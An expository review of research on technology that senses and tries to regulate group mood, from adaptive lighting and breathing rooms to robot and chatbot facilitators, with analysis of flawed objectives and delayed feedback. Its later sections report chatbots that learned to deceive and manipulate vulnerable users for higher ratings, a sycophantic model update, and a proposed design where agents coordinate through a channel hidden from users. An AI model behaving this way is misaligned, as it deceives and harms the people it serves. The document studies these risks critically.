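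Ng and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, which they describe as speculative and have not tested. They would record the brain activity, heartbeat, skin conductance and movement of more than 1,000 people listening to varied music. A neural network would learn how musical features such as tempo, loudness and harmony relate to these signals, and a second layer would adapt the model to people whose responses differ from the average. The system would then turn each of two people's signals into music for the other, with the aim of synchronising their bodies and perhaps bringing them closer.

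The design avoids labels such as "calm", which Ng and colleagues consider subjective and culturally biased. This removes one source of error but leaves the system without a target for how people should feel, and a loop that copies people's states can amplify them.

Suppose Anna's heart rate rises by 10 beats a minute, which speeds up Ben's music and raises his heart rate by 5. If his rise affects Anna's music and heart rate in the same way, it adds only 2.5 beats to hers, and the excitement dies away. But if each person's rise were 1.2 times the other's, Anna's 10 beats would raise Ben's heart rate by 12, which would then raise hers by 14.4, and the excitement would grow with each round until something stopped it. Ng and colleagues suggest "interaction circuit-breakers", although mainly to prevent dependence on the system.

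*Cyborg synchrony*, a university summary from NYU Tisch, states that the system "can evoke empathy". A first test could involve two participants, Anna and Ben. Ben would hear music controlled by Anna's live signals in some sessions and by a stranger's recorded signals in others, without being told which. If he felt equally close to Anna in both, the live link between their bodies would not explain the closeness.

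### Temperature and air

A hot, stuffy room can make people tired and irritable, so temperature and ventilation plausibly affect mood. In Wu and colleagues' interviews about shared workspaces, one participant complained that the heat and bad air in a meeting room were "not helpful for attention and mood". The 2025 review also cites experiments in which physical warmth affected trust, but attempts to repeat some of the best-known findings on warmth have failed.

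Air is slow to change. If fresh air mixes evenly through a room, the time it takes to complete about 63% of a change is the room's volume divided by the flow of fresh air. For a 60-cubic-metre meeting room with 10 litres a second for each of five people, this is

60 m³ / 0.05 m³ per second = 1,200 seconds

or 20 minutes. Software that adjusted the ventilation every two minutes, like the lamps in the meeting room, would make ten adjustments before most of the first one had taken effect. It could easily overcorrect. Walls and furniture store heat, so temperature can take longer still.

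Body sensors may also be unnecessary for this job, because a thermometer and a carbon dioxide sensor can detect a hot or stuffy room directly, without the errors of estimating how five people feel.

Wu and colleagues' interviews suggest a limit to what any of these adjustments can achieve. Participants treated good light, fresh air and quiet as minimum requirements, and associated a good group mood more with clear agendas, low hierarchy, well-timed breaks, familiar colleagues and tables that let people face one another. The interviews recorded the recollections of university groups and did not measure effects, but they suggest that a trial of any adaptive room could include a simple comparison with a ten-minute break.

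### Projected surroundings

Projected scenes may help people recover from stress by giving them something restful to look at, and a computer can change the scene in seconds. The MIT office, a windowless room of 4.2 by 2.8 metres, had a wide screen behind the desk and 20 colour-changing ceiling lamps. Its library of more than 30 scenes included forests, cafés, train rides and a roller coaster.

In the 2017 experiment with 29 people, the scenes changed participants' body signals and their ratings of how well they could focus or recover. This is reasonable evidence at the timer level for people working alone. But participants heard the sound through noise-cancelling headphones, which would be impractical for a group trying to talk.

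Zhao's 2017 thesis describes a closed-loop controller for such spaces and reports better ratings for focus and stress recovery, and estimated energy savings of 52% compared with constant lighting. By 2018, the team had a desk that collected over 30 body signals and could show running water when its user was stressed, according to Nextgov's *This Desk Changes When It Senses Your Stress At Work* (2018). The later test on nine people did not replay the same scenes without the link to body signals, so it could not show whether that link helped even a single user.

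MIT Media Lab's *Smart office uses biosensors and machine learning to optimize individual work environments* presents the work as a way to improve the atmosphere for each individual, which leaves open how to choose one scene for a whole meeting.

### Rooms that breathe

A moving room can affect the body by giving people a rhythm to breathe with. *ExoBuilding* (Schnädelbach, Glover and Irune, 2010) describes an early example from Nottingham, a tent that changed shape as the person inside breathed. Heartbeats produced sound and light, and skin conductance controlled a projection on the fabric. Motors moved the tent's spine by up to 30 centimetres.

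The University of Nottingham (2014) reported that users breathed more slowly, had improved heart rate patterns and felt relaxed. Jaeger (2015), in *Enacted Embodiment in Adaptive Architecture*, then found that the tent could still change occupants' breathing rate after they lost control of it. Some people may have followed the tent without thinking, while others may have deliberately matched it to keep a sense of control.

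This comes close to an unlinked control, but the outcome measured was breathing, not mood, and one can change without the other. *Exploring Biofeedback with a Tangible Interface Designed for Relaxation* describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which heart rate variability was higher after a breathing exercise but reported anxiety was no different.

Jaeger also built WABI, a structure with two moving sections for two people. Their body signals were most synchronised when each person was surrounded by movements driven by the other's signals. The study was exploratory and relied largely on interviews. The movements gave each person the other's rhythm to follow, so higher synchrony does not show that they felt better. A more recent installation, *Sýmpnoia*, turns breathing into movement, light and sound for an audience, but NYU Shanghai's description of it gives no evidence of an effect on mood.

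The Nottingham researchers also tried the tent with yoga groups. For a class of 12, the tent rose for three seconds and fell for three, regardless of how anyone was breathing. Some students found that the rhythm helped them breathe together, while others found it too fast or disliked its regularity.

In further sessions, a yoga teacher and a student could have the tent move with either person's breathing or at a steady rhythm. They found each other's breathing too erratic to follow and felt more connected when both followed the steady rhythm. Body signals were more useful for showing them how their partner was doing.

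The researchers also projected a symbol that brightened when the pair's breathing was correlated over the last eight seconds. The pair liked it, but eight seconds covers little more than one breath at ten breaths a minute. Two people breathing at the same pace without following each other would have a correlation above about 0.5 roughly a third of the time, because their breaths lined up by chance.

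These were the impressions of two experienced practitioners, and no one measured mood or tested an unlinked version of the symbol. Still, they preferred the timer to the sensors for bringing them together.

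## Can a chatbot or robot regulate emotions within a group?

A chatbot or robot can respond to a particular remark and address a particular person, whereas a lamp does the same thing to everyone in the room. Experiments show that such agents can change how much people talk and how close they feel to one another. But most of the agents followed a script or had a human operator, and few studies included groups without an agent. There is little evidence so far that software can detect a group's feelings and improve them by speaking up.

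### One cycle in a conversation

Suppose the five colleagues from the meeting room are discussing the budget in a group chat. Ben calls Anna's plan stupid, and Anna, who had been writing every minute, stops. The software scores Ben's message as hostile and detects that Anna has stopped writing. It posts that the remark was harsh and asks Ben what worries him about the plan. It then monitors the replies, posting nothing more if Ben explains himself and Anna rejoins, but trying something else if the quarrel goes on.

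That message tries to repair an insult. Other common interventions are naming a feeling ("this seems to be getting frustrating"), inviting a quiet member to speak, and reframing, or offering a more hopeful view of a setback. The right choice depends on why the mood has soured. Javed and Jamali (2023), in *Modeling Group Dynamics for Personalized Robot-Mediated Interactions*, suggest that prompting a quiet student can help in a healthy group but could put a shy student under pressure if others dominate the discussion. In that case, they propose that the robot rephrase a domineering comment constructively, though they did not test this.

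Li, Schijve and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitating Co-regulation*, built a system for parents and children that uses MiRo-E, a robot that resembles a small mammal. Software transcribed speech, and the language model GPT-4o produced a reply and a code for one of six behaviours. The code for sadness made the robot lower its gaze, back away and sigh. A human operator could pause the robot or block a reply. In a test with six parent–child pairs, the operator never had to block a reply, and children often petted the robot when it acted sad. The researchers studied engagement and trust but did not measure whether anyone became calmer.

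The language model in that system inferred from context who was speaking. That may work for a parent and a child, but among five colleagues, a mistake could lead the robot to comfort the person who insulted someone instead of the person who was insulted.

An agent also needs a way to decide when to stay silent. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a language model that made this decision turn by turn for two robots while 24 groups (66 students in total) agreed on how to split the rent of a shared flat. The study collected 610 of these decisions and the model's explanation for each.

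### GremoBot

An early chatbot that closed the whole loop was GremoBot, which Peng, Kim and Ma (2019), in *GremoBot*, built for the chat program Slack. Commercial software gave each message a sentiment score *s*ᵢ from 0 to 1, where 1 is most positive, and GremoBot averaged the *n* messages of the last 90 seconds:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ

If *S* fell below 0.33, or if three of the last ten messages were negative, GremoBot posted a reassuring comment, a chart of the group's sentiment and a tip. It responded similarly after a pause, whose length was set at 30 to 42 seconds depending on the task. The researchers had written all the comments and tips in advance.

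Nine teams of three graduate students each did three 15-minute tasks: choosing items for survival in a desert, thinking up environmental activities, and debating how to promote a business. GremoBot intervened 193 times, about once every two minutes. Most of these interventions (138) followed a pause, which may only mean that people are thinking, and the other 55 followed negative messages.

Participants rated its usefulness between 3.3 and 4.0 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some said that a rising line on the chart made them happier. Others saw the chart fall when they had noticed no change in mood. The survival task makes such errors likely. If "we'd die without water" scored 0.1, "the torch is useless" 0.2 and "keep the mirror" 0.6, the mean would be 0.3, and GremoBot would reassure a team that was getting on well.

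The experiment had no teams without GremoBot, and comparing sentiment before and after each message cannot replace that control group, because sentiment is likely to rise anyway after the unusual lows that trigger a message. If a team's score usually stays around 0.5 and drops to 0.3 for a minute and a half, the next score will probably be closer to 0.5 with or without a message. Software that learned from such recoveries would overestimate the effect of its messages. A fair test would withhold the message at random on half of the occasions that trigger it.

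### Insults and admissions

In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (2015), Jung, Martelaro and Hinds studied 57 teams, with 114 participants, during a problem-solving task. Each team experienced either a negative remark about the task or a personal attack, and a robot either tried to repair the damage or did not. According to Javed and Jamali, the robot drew attention to the attack, called it inappropriate and added a humorous reminder to stay positive. A person controlled the robot, so the experiment tested the intervention, not whether software could recognise an insult.

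Contrary to expectation, the robot's repair made teams more aware of the conflict after a personal attack. A robot that points out an insult also makes it harder to ignore. This could help a team that would otherwise avoid the problem, but it isn't the same as calming people down. Each of the four conditions had only about 14 teams.

A robot can also try to relax people by showing weakness. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people played 30 rounds of a railway-building game with a humanoid robot. After every round, the robot made a vulnerable comment, such as admitting a mistake, made a neutral comment about the task, or said nothing.

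People in the groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between the humans. People divided the talking more evenly in groups with a speaking robot, whether vulnerable or neutral, than in groups with the silent one.

The evidence on feelings is weaker. In written comments after the game, people who had played with the vulnerable robot more often described their group as positive and fun, but not as more supportive. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this kind, and the lowest *p* value was 0.01, which would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The experiment shows that a robot's choice of words matters. But the robot spoke after every round whatever the mood, so the experiment did not test whether a robot should choose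 its words by sensing how people feel.

Support from a robot may partly replace support from people. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* reports an experiment with teams of three people (two insiders and an outsider) and a robot. When the robot gave the outsider verbal support, the outsider contributed more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer small signs of encouragement, such as "mm-hmm". A system that measured only the outsider's contributions would not detect this drop in encouragement.

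### Agreement, disagreement and closeness

A robot's opinion of what people say can affect how they feel about each other. *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Ting-Han Lin and colleagues in which pairs of strangers answered personal questions, such as what matters most for a life well lived. After each answer, a robot agreed or disagreed with it.

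The first experiment, with 172 people, used a humanoid robot that spoke. Partners felt closer to each other when it agreed with them and more distant when it consistently disagreed. The second, with 150 people, used a robot like a desk lamp that could only nod or shake its head. Partners felt closer when it treated them both the same way, and closest when it disagreed with both. The researchers suggest that the lamp had become a "common enemy".

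The two robots differed in appearance and speech, and one experiment studied museum visitors in the United States while the other studied students in Israel. Any of these differences could explain why the results diverged. In both experiments, the researchers fixed the pattern of feedback beforehand, so they tested the actuator but not a closed loop.

A system may not need a body to have a pleasant effect on people. In *Ice-Breaking Technology*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that people reported more happiness and connection after a conversation guided by either a humanoid robot or a computer screen than after one guided by a poster.

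### Language models as facilitators

Language models readily produce suitable advice without needing scripts like GremoBot's. *Designing Emotion Regulation Support in Online Group Learning* tested an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot as a support agent for students learning together online. Most of its messages contained strategies recommended by theories of emotion regulation, more often for the group than for individuals. Students found it moderately usable but disagreed about whether it was effective. They also commented on its timing and wordiness, which can make advice unhelpful even when it follows the theory.

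*MIRACLE* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured the students as well as the messages. The system included an agent that monitored a group's chat and shared whiteboard for frustration, inactivity or lack of progress. When it detected any of these, it flashed a lightbulb icon and offered encouragement. One class of 42 fifth-graders used the system for a two-hour design project, while a parallel class of 48 used a general GPT assistant that replied only when asked.

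The class with the new system improved more in planning and monitoring its work. Its average score for emotion regulation rose by 1.3 points while the other class's fell by 0.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). The questionnaire covered how well students regulate emotions together, not how they felt during the project. The researchers suspect that two hours was too short for students to develop this skill. In interviews, several students described the lightbulb as comforting. The study compared only two classes, which may have differed in other ways.

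An AI teammate may make a group feel worse more easily than it can make it feel better. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared groups that had a contrarian AI, a supportive AI or no AI. Psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed, was clearly lower with the contrarian AI. With the supportive AI, it was no higher than in the groups without AI.

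*Learning to GUIDE the Group*, by Liu, Kuo and colleagues, is the largest 2026 trial with a direct question about anger. A language model first wrote its own playbook from text conversations between people and the ratings participants gave afterwards. A second model compared successive versions without being told which was newer, and the system kept the rules that helped. The final 53 rules favour restraint. For example, the facilitator should stay silent during rapid exchanges and ask one person one focused question.

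The researchers then used this playbook, without further changes, in 462 live conversations among 154 groups of three. They compared the ratings with those from 432 earlier conversations, in which the facilitator had followed instructions written by experts.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Experts' instructions | Learned playbook | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger | 1.60 | 1.42 | < 0.001 |
| Comfort speaking | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
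| Psychological safety | 4.62 | 4.67 | 0.057 |
| Feeling heard | 4.35 | 4.40 | 0.20 |

The fall in friction is small but fairly clear. Its cause is less certain because the two sets of conversations involved different people at different times, and the second set of participants was more sceptical of AI facilitators before starting. There were also no groups without a facilitator. The learned playbook produced 25% fewer interventions, and participants had complained that the earlier facilitator was pushy. The new version may have reduced friction mainly by irritating people less, in which case a facilitator that never spoke might have scored better still.

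In the second study of *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 675 people in groups of three held five-minute text discussions about dividing money between charities. Each group had one discussion with no facilitator and two with different kinds of AI facilitator, in random order. The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but participants preferred having one.

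Their main reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. A system built to improve feelings could therefore score well by making people feel included, even if the same person kept doing most of the talking. The facilitators also shifted the amounts for some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, so an agent meant to help with the mood or the process can also influence the decision.

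### Eighteen anxiety support groups

Support groups are a natural place to try such an agent because people come to them to talk about their distress. In *Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups* (2026), Dust, Soleymani and colleagues studied 96 people at a US university in 18 online groups. An animated robot led each group through four rounds of discussion about academic stress. Each group met once, and the researchers excluded people with high scores on a depression questionnaire.

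A human operator ran the robot in every session, choosing when it should speak, nod, chuckle or look sad. In nine sessions, the researchers told participants about the operator. In the other nine, they said the robot was autonomous and revealed the truth afterwards.

Software tracked head movements in the video and compared each speaker's movements with each listener's in three-second windows. It used the highest correlation across lags, as with Anna's and Ben's heart rates. When Anna is speaking, she leads if Ben nods just after she does and follows if her head moves after his. These measurements came from recordings and did not affect what the robot did.

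People whose movements were more strongly synchronised with others' reported less negative affect afterwards, with adjustment for how they had felt beforehand. Negative affect was 0.17 lower for each standard deviation increase in synchrony. Speakers who tended to follow their listeners reported more negative affect (0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of lag) and more anxiety (0.25 standard deviations). No measure of synchrony was significantly related to positive affect.

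The finding about following is more solid than the one about synchrony's strength. The researchers acknowledge that the study had too few people to detect the effect of strength reliably. They also tested three measures of synchrony against three outcomes, and the *p* value of 0.023 for strength was one of the nine results. If the nine tests were independent, at least one would give a *p* value that low by chance about 19% of the time.

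Both findings are correlations. Becoming anxious may lead a speaker to watch the listeners closely and copy their movements. Slow internet connections could also have distorted the lags. The surrogate data were only shuffled recordings, so some of the synchrony the paper calls "genuine" may be due to chance.

People who believed the robot was autonomous were more synchronised than those who knew about the operator. They also reported less anxiety, by 0.22 standard deviations, but the reported precision of that result is doubtful. The paper gives a standard error of 0.066, but about 0.16 would be normal for 96 people split in half. The difference would not be significant with an error that large.

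Dust and colleagues conclude that robot-led groups show patterns similar to those in human-led therapy. They had no comparison groups with a human leader or without a leader, so they cannot tell whether the robot helped anyone. They propose that future autonomous facilitators could use synchrony as an objective function, and might adjust their prompts or the speaking order in response to it. They also warn that simply maximising synchrony may not be justified, since their results depended on who was following whom.

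### Several agents with a shared plan

*Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions* (Koch, Nahulan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which several agents work together on a group's mood. Each agent would estimate the mood of the people it talks to and share the estimate with the other agents. Software would group similar moods, identify the dominant one and choose a coordinated response, which the agents would carry out by adapting their tone and wording. A feedback loop would track how people's moods change, and reinforcement learning would adjust the timing and style of the responses and the choice of agent.

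In one version, the agents join the humans' conversation but coordinate through a hidden channel. If Anna seemed irritated and Ben anxious, one agent might make a joke while another reassured Ben, and neither Anna nor Ben would know that the messages were coordinated. The goal is "emotional convergence", and the agents direct their responses at people whose mood differs from the group's, which would include Anna even if she had good reason to be irritated.

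The paper describes a patent application assigned to IBM that was still pending at the time. According to its abstract, the paper includes experimental results, but it contains only three imagined uses, in customer service, online mental health support and remote medical care. No data support the paper's claim that the framework "proves effective".

Parts of the idea exist. The system for fifth-graders had several coordinated agents, but only one of them monitored emotion, and it signaled its presence with a flashing light. Koch and colleagues describe an earlier quiz game for two people and two agents, in which empathic agents increased the players' satisfaction and number of contributions. To find out whether sharing moods between agents adds anything, researchers would have to run the same agents with the hidden channel on for some groups and off for others.

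## What can go wrong when software optimises a group's mood?

The agents in IBM's design would steer a group towards "emotional convergence", but people can converge on misery as easily as on contentment. Any system that optimises a group's mood is optimising a number that somebody chose. Even if the system measured everyone's feelings perfectly, it could do harm if that number left someone out or improved for the wrong reason.

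### Whom the target serves

A system might score each person's arousal from 0 to 10 and aim for a group mean of 5. If one group scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 and another scores 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, both means are 5. The system would not adjust either group, although the second includes someone close to sleep and someone close to panic. The sum of squared distances from the target would distinguish them, since it is 0 for the first group and 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40 for the second.

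Even with a better measure, the system may have no better action available. If its only actuator is a set of lamps that shifts everyone's arousal by the same amount, no setting brings the total below 40. Dimmer light would help the agitated person but push the drowsy one closer to sleep. The total can fall only if people respond differently to the light or the system can act on each of them separately.

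In a lopsided group, what the lamps do depends on the objective function. The five colleagues discussing the budget scored 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2 on this scale. The table shows the best shift in arousal, applied equally to all five, for each of four objectives. The first three have a target of 5. For the fourth, the colleagues have a deadline and want to be at 9, 7, 7, 7 and 5 respectively.

| What the system minimises | Best shift | New scores |
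|---|---|---|
| Distance of the mean from 5 | −1 | 7, 6, 6, 5, 1 |
| Total distance of all five people from 5 | −2 | 6, 5, 5, 4, 0 |
| Distance of the worst-off person from 5 | 0 | 8, 7, 7, 6, 2 |
| Total squared distance from each person's own target | +1 | 9, 8, 8, 7, 3 |

The same readings can make the system dim the lamps, brighten them or leave them alone, depending on what it optimises. Minimising the group's total distance from the target serves the majority but sends the drowsy person to 0. Protecting the worst-off person leaves the other four more agitated than the target. Individual targets reflect what people want, but the system has to ask them, and their answers may change during the meeting.

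People may also exaggerate to get their way. If five colleagues want brightness levels of 40, 50, 50, 50 and 60%, the mean is 50%. The last person can raise it to 58% by asking for 100%. The median would stay at 50%, but it ignores how strongly the minority feels. *smartSDH* (2020), a study of building control, describes rewarding occupants who compromise over shared conditions. That could ease resentment, but someone has to pay for the rewards, and people could invent objections to collect them.

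These objectives also make different assumptions about the scores. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies welfare economics to shared systems such as power grids. Adding up scores makes sense only if one point matters as much to Anna as to Ben. Protecting the worst-off person requires only knowing who that is. The Nash objective, which multiplies people's improvements over a fixed worst case, requires no comparison between people. It also favours shared benefits, since improvements of 2 and 2 give a product of 4, while 4 and 0 give 0.

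The Nash objective suits arousal scores because each person's score is measured against their own earlier readings, not against other people's. But someone has to define the worst case, which is easier for electricity, where the worst case can be no power at all, than for mood.

Research on television recommendations provides some evidence for multiplying individual scores. Masthoff and Gatt give an example in *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment* in which three people rate ten items and have time for six. The six items with the highest average ratings include one that two people rate 10 and the third rates 1. In Masthoff's earlier comparison of ten methods, multiplying the ratings did best at satisfying everyone. However, the methods used ratings of items, not estimates of mood from body signals.

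Rescaling the scores can itself introduce bias. Say Anna's discomfort is 2 in dim light and 4 in bright light, and Ben's is the reverse. Software that divides each person's discomfort by the range of their readings rates the two settings equally, because both ranges are 2. Then a fire alarm frightens Ben and his range grows to 6, which makes his discomfort count for less. Dim light now scores 2/2 + 4/6 = 1.67 and bright light scores 4/2 + 2/6 = 2.33, so the software picks dim light, which Ben finds less comfortable. Hall and colleagues use a similar example to show how an irrelevant event can change a group's ranking of two options.

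They also warn against minimising inequality by itself. Discomfort scores of 3 and 3 are better than 1 and 2 on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, although both people are worse off. Aiming only for emotional convergence has the same flaw, because people can converge on a worse mood.

Even temperature, which is much simpler than mood, is hard to set for a group. In an example from *Humans-in-the-Building* (2024), two people in a room feel cold (+1), one feels hot (−1) and one is comfortable (0). The values add up to 1, although three of the four people are uncomfortable. The paper's solution is to keep the room at temperatures where the sum is 0, but two cold people and two hot people would also sum to 0. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) compared three ways of combining occupants' predicted comfort into a single target. On average, none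 made more than 70% of people fully comfortable, though all three kept over 86.5% within one step of full comfort on the rating scale.

### Late corrections

A system with a well-chosen target can still make a group's mood less stable if its readings are old. If a group's arousal is 4 points too high and the system corrects by 1.2 times the error at each step, then with up-to-date readings the error goes from 4 to 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, then to 0.16, and soon becomes negligible.

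If each correction instead uses the previous step's reading, the error *e* follows

*e*(*k*+1) = *e*(*k*) − 1.2*e*(*k*−1)

If both readings start at 4, the next errors are −0.8, −5.6, −4.64, 2.08 and 7.65, and the swings keep growing. After the first correction, the group is already slightly too calm, but the system responds to the old reading of 4 and calms it further. Real lamps would soon reach their limits, and the room would swing between their brightest and dimmest settings.

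The obvious remedy is a weaker correction, which lets the loop settle, but slowly. At a strength of 0.5, the same delayed loop gives errors of 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.25. With one adjustment every two minutes, those seven steps take 14 minutes, by which point the meeting may have moved on.

The older the readings, the weaker the correction must be. For this simple loop, errors die away only if the strength is below 2 with current readings, below 1 with readings one step old, and below about 0.45 with readings three steps old. The one-minute windows that suit fNIRS synchrony describe the group as it was about half a minute earlier, on average. A system that used them to adjust the lights every ten seconds would be using readings about three steps old, so it would have to correct less than half of the gap at each step to remain stable.

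People calm down without help. Masthoff and Gatt model satisfaction as a feeling that shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step. If 80% of an irritation remains after each step, an irritation of 10 falls to about 5 in three steps. A system that doesn't account for this will try to calm people who have already recovered.

Formal guarantees may not help much either. Hall and colleagues note that, with one common type of controller, engineers can certify that the outcome is fair once the system has settled, but not while it is still adjusting. In a one-hour meeting with six agenda items, the system might never settle, so the guarantee might never apply.

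### When the score improves but the people are no better off

An arousal score is a proxy, a measurement that stands in for something harder to measure. Someone who installs lamps to lower a group's skin conductance wants the group to be calm, presumably because calm is good for them. Software that optimises the score can lower it without making people calmer, or make them calmer without benefiting them.

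If Anna objects that the budget would leave her team short of staff, voices may rise, and the group's arousal scores with them. An AI facilitator built to minimise arousal could lower the scores by changing the subject or calling on someone else whenever Anna speaks. The readings would be accurate and the room calmer, but the group would miss her warning and the budget would still leave her team short of staff.

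A system that reads emotion from faces and voices can reward people for hiding what they feel. If frowning brings a reassuring message every few minutes, staff will learn to smile. People can control their faces and, to some extent, their body signals. This weakens Hall and colleagues' argument that a measured proxy is trustworthy because nobody can misreport it, though the argument may hold for the output of a solar panel.

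Koch and colleagues imagine use cases that show how a system could hide the cause of a complaint. In one, a customer is frustrated that a product is out of stock, and the assistant responds with encouragement, empathy and alternatives. Koch and colleagues count the result as better user retention and trust in the brand. In another, the system connects someone distressed by online bullying with sympathetic peers and makes distressing content less visible. Both responses might be kind, but if the software measures only the person's mood, it can score just as well when the product stays out of stock and the bullying continues out of sight.

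Synchrony can be similarly misleading. Dust and colleagues suggest that a speaker who keeps following listeners' movements may be uncertain or in an unequal relationship with them. They also cite psychotherapy research in which synchronised body movement generally accompanied better results and synchronised voices accompanied worse ones. A system that synchronised people's voices could therefore make results worse.

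Even when software asks people directly how they feel, their answers can depend on when it asks. Masthoff and Gatt describe an experiment on colonoscopies in which half the patients had a short extra period of pain at the end. These patients later reported significantly less pain than the others, because people's memories depend heavily on the worst moment and the ending. Software that optimised ratings given after an hour-long meeting could therefore learn to improve the last five minutes and neglect the other 55. Asking throughout the meeting would avoid this, but it would also interrupt people constantly.

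The largest experiment on mood and software also relied on a proxy, the emotional words in users' posts. Researchers altered the emotional content of the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users, and those who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negative ones. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accurately describe the result as a shift in *expressed* emotion, since word counts don't show how the writers felt. The researchers didn't adjust the feeds in response to users' posts, so the experiment tested only the actuator of a closed-loop system.

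### Changing people to suit the system

A learning system can also raise its score by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with mathematical toy models. In one, Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories −100, but that exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later one 100. Three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 0. A system that plans three or more steps ahead and adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

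A mood system could do something similar to a team. Colleagues who value open argument might at first dislike having a facilitator smooth over every disagreement. After some months, they might lose the habit of arguing and come to prefer quiet meetings, which are much easier for the system to provide. Their ratings would rise and would sincerely reflect what they now prefer.

The problem is especially direct for mood because, in this model, a person's emotions help determine their ratings. Masthoff and Gatt describe an experiment in which people in a shopping mall who had received a small gift later said that their cars and televisions worked better than other people said theirs did. A system that cheers people up before asking them to rate it may get a better rating without giving better service.

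Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts, and found a flaw in each.

| Which wants the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | Creating wants that are easy to satisfy pays off |
| Their wants at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their wants at the start | The person cannot change their mind |
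| The wants they would have had without the system | The system cannot help them develop better ones |
| Current wants, as long as the system doesn't influence them | The system can do very little |
| Current wants, looking one step ahead | Quick gains such as clickbait win |
| Wants that the designer considers correct | The designer may be wrong |
| All the wants they might come to have, each of which must favour the action over inaction or be indifferent | Often only inaction qualifies |

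*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to users' past preferences become outdated as circumstances change, so holding people to their starting preferences may be less cautious than it looks. For example, a team that asked for calm in January may need to have an argument in June.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such behaviour in practice. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users were considering something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, though the researchers concede that it is unrealistic for every user to react this way. The chatbot learned to leave out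 the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

In another test, on therapy-style conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In a company of 50, 2% is one person, so the average rating would barely reveal the problem and the other 49 would have no reason to complain.

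*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used an audience's approval as the reward. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between versions, and training reinforced the majority's choice. After training, one model's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against those of its untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. For the other model, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, but harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten comparisons across both models. Real people preferred the sales pitches written after training in 56% of 925 comparisons, so at least some of what a model learns from simulated people works on real ones.

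A related failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update included a new reward based on users' ratings, which probably contributed to this behaviour along with other changes. Users in small trials had liked the new version, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

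All of this evidence comes from toy models, simulations and chatbots that talk to one person or write for an audience. None of them regulated the mood of a group in a room. The evidence shows that the incentive exists and that ordinary training can exploit it, but not how quickly it would matter in other settings. A system that can only change the brightness of lamps has far fewer ways to manipulate people than one that can talk or write to them.

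### Learning by trying things on people

With four brightness levels and three kinds of music, a learning system has 12 combinations to try. If each combination needs 64 meetings, the number needed to detect a moderate difference in the lamp trial, the system needs 768 meetings in total. A team that met weekly would take almost 15 years to hold them, and many of those meetings would take place under bad settings.

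Software can save time by dropping combinations that start badly, but it could then drop a good one after a few unlucky meetings. Pooling data from many teams is faster, but assumes that they respond alike. Asking a team to rate its mood after every trial may also change the mood, because people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, according to research cited by Kanwal and Tran.

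Because group members influence one another, the system can also misjudge the effect of its messages. Suppose a private message to Anna lowers her arousal by 2 points, and her calmer voice lowers Ben's by 1. Comparing Anna with Ben, who received no message, gives an estimated effect of 1 point, although the group's total arousal fell by 3. If Ben instead resents the attention Anna gets and his arousal rises by 1, the estimate is 3 points, although the total fell by only 1. A system that learned from such comparisons would undervalue messages that calm everyone and overvalue those that calm one person but upset another.

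Assigning whole groups to different treatments solves this problem but requires many groups. Switching the treatment on and off within one group requires fewer, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next.

Training a system on simulated people avoids experimenting on real ones. Williams and colleagues included no real users in their experiments, partly because repeatedly releasing their chatbots to collect ratings could raise ethical problems. But a system trained this way learns how simulated people respond, and real coworkers may respond differently.

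### What other remedies cost

Personal actuators such as headphones remove the need for a shared target, but the system needs more information about each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours individual models but warns that software could exploit a person's known emotional vulnerabilities, or gradually shift their preferences towards whatever is commercially useful.

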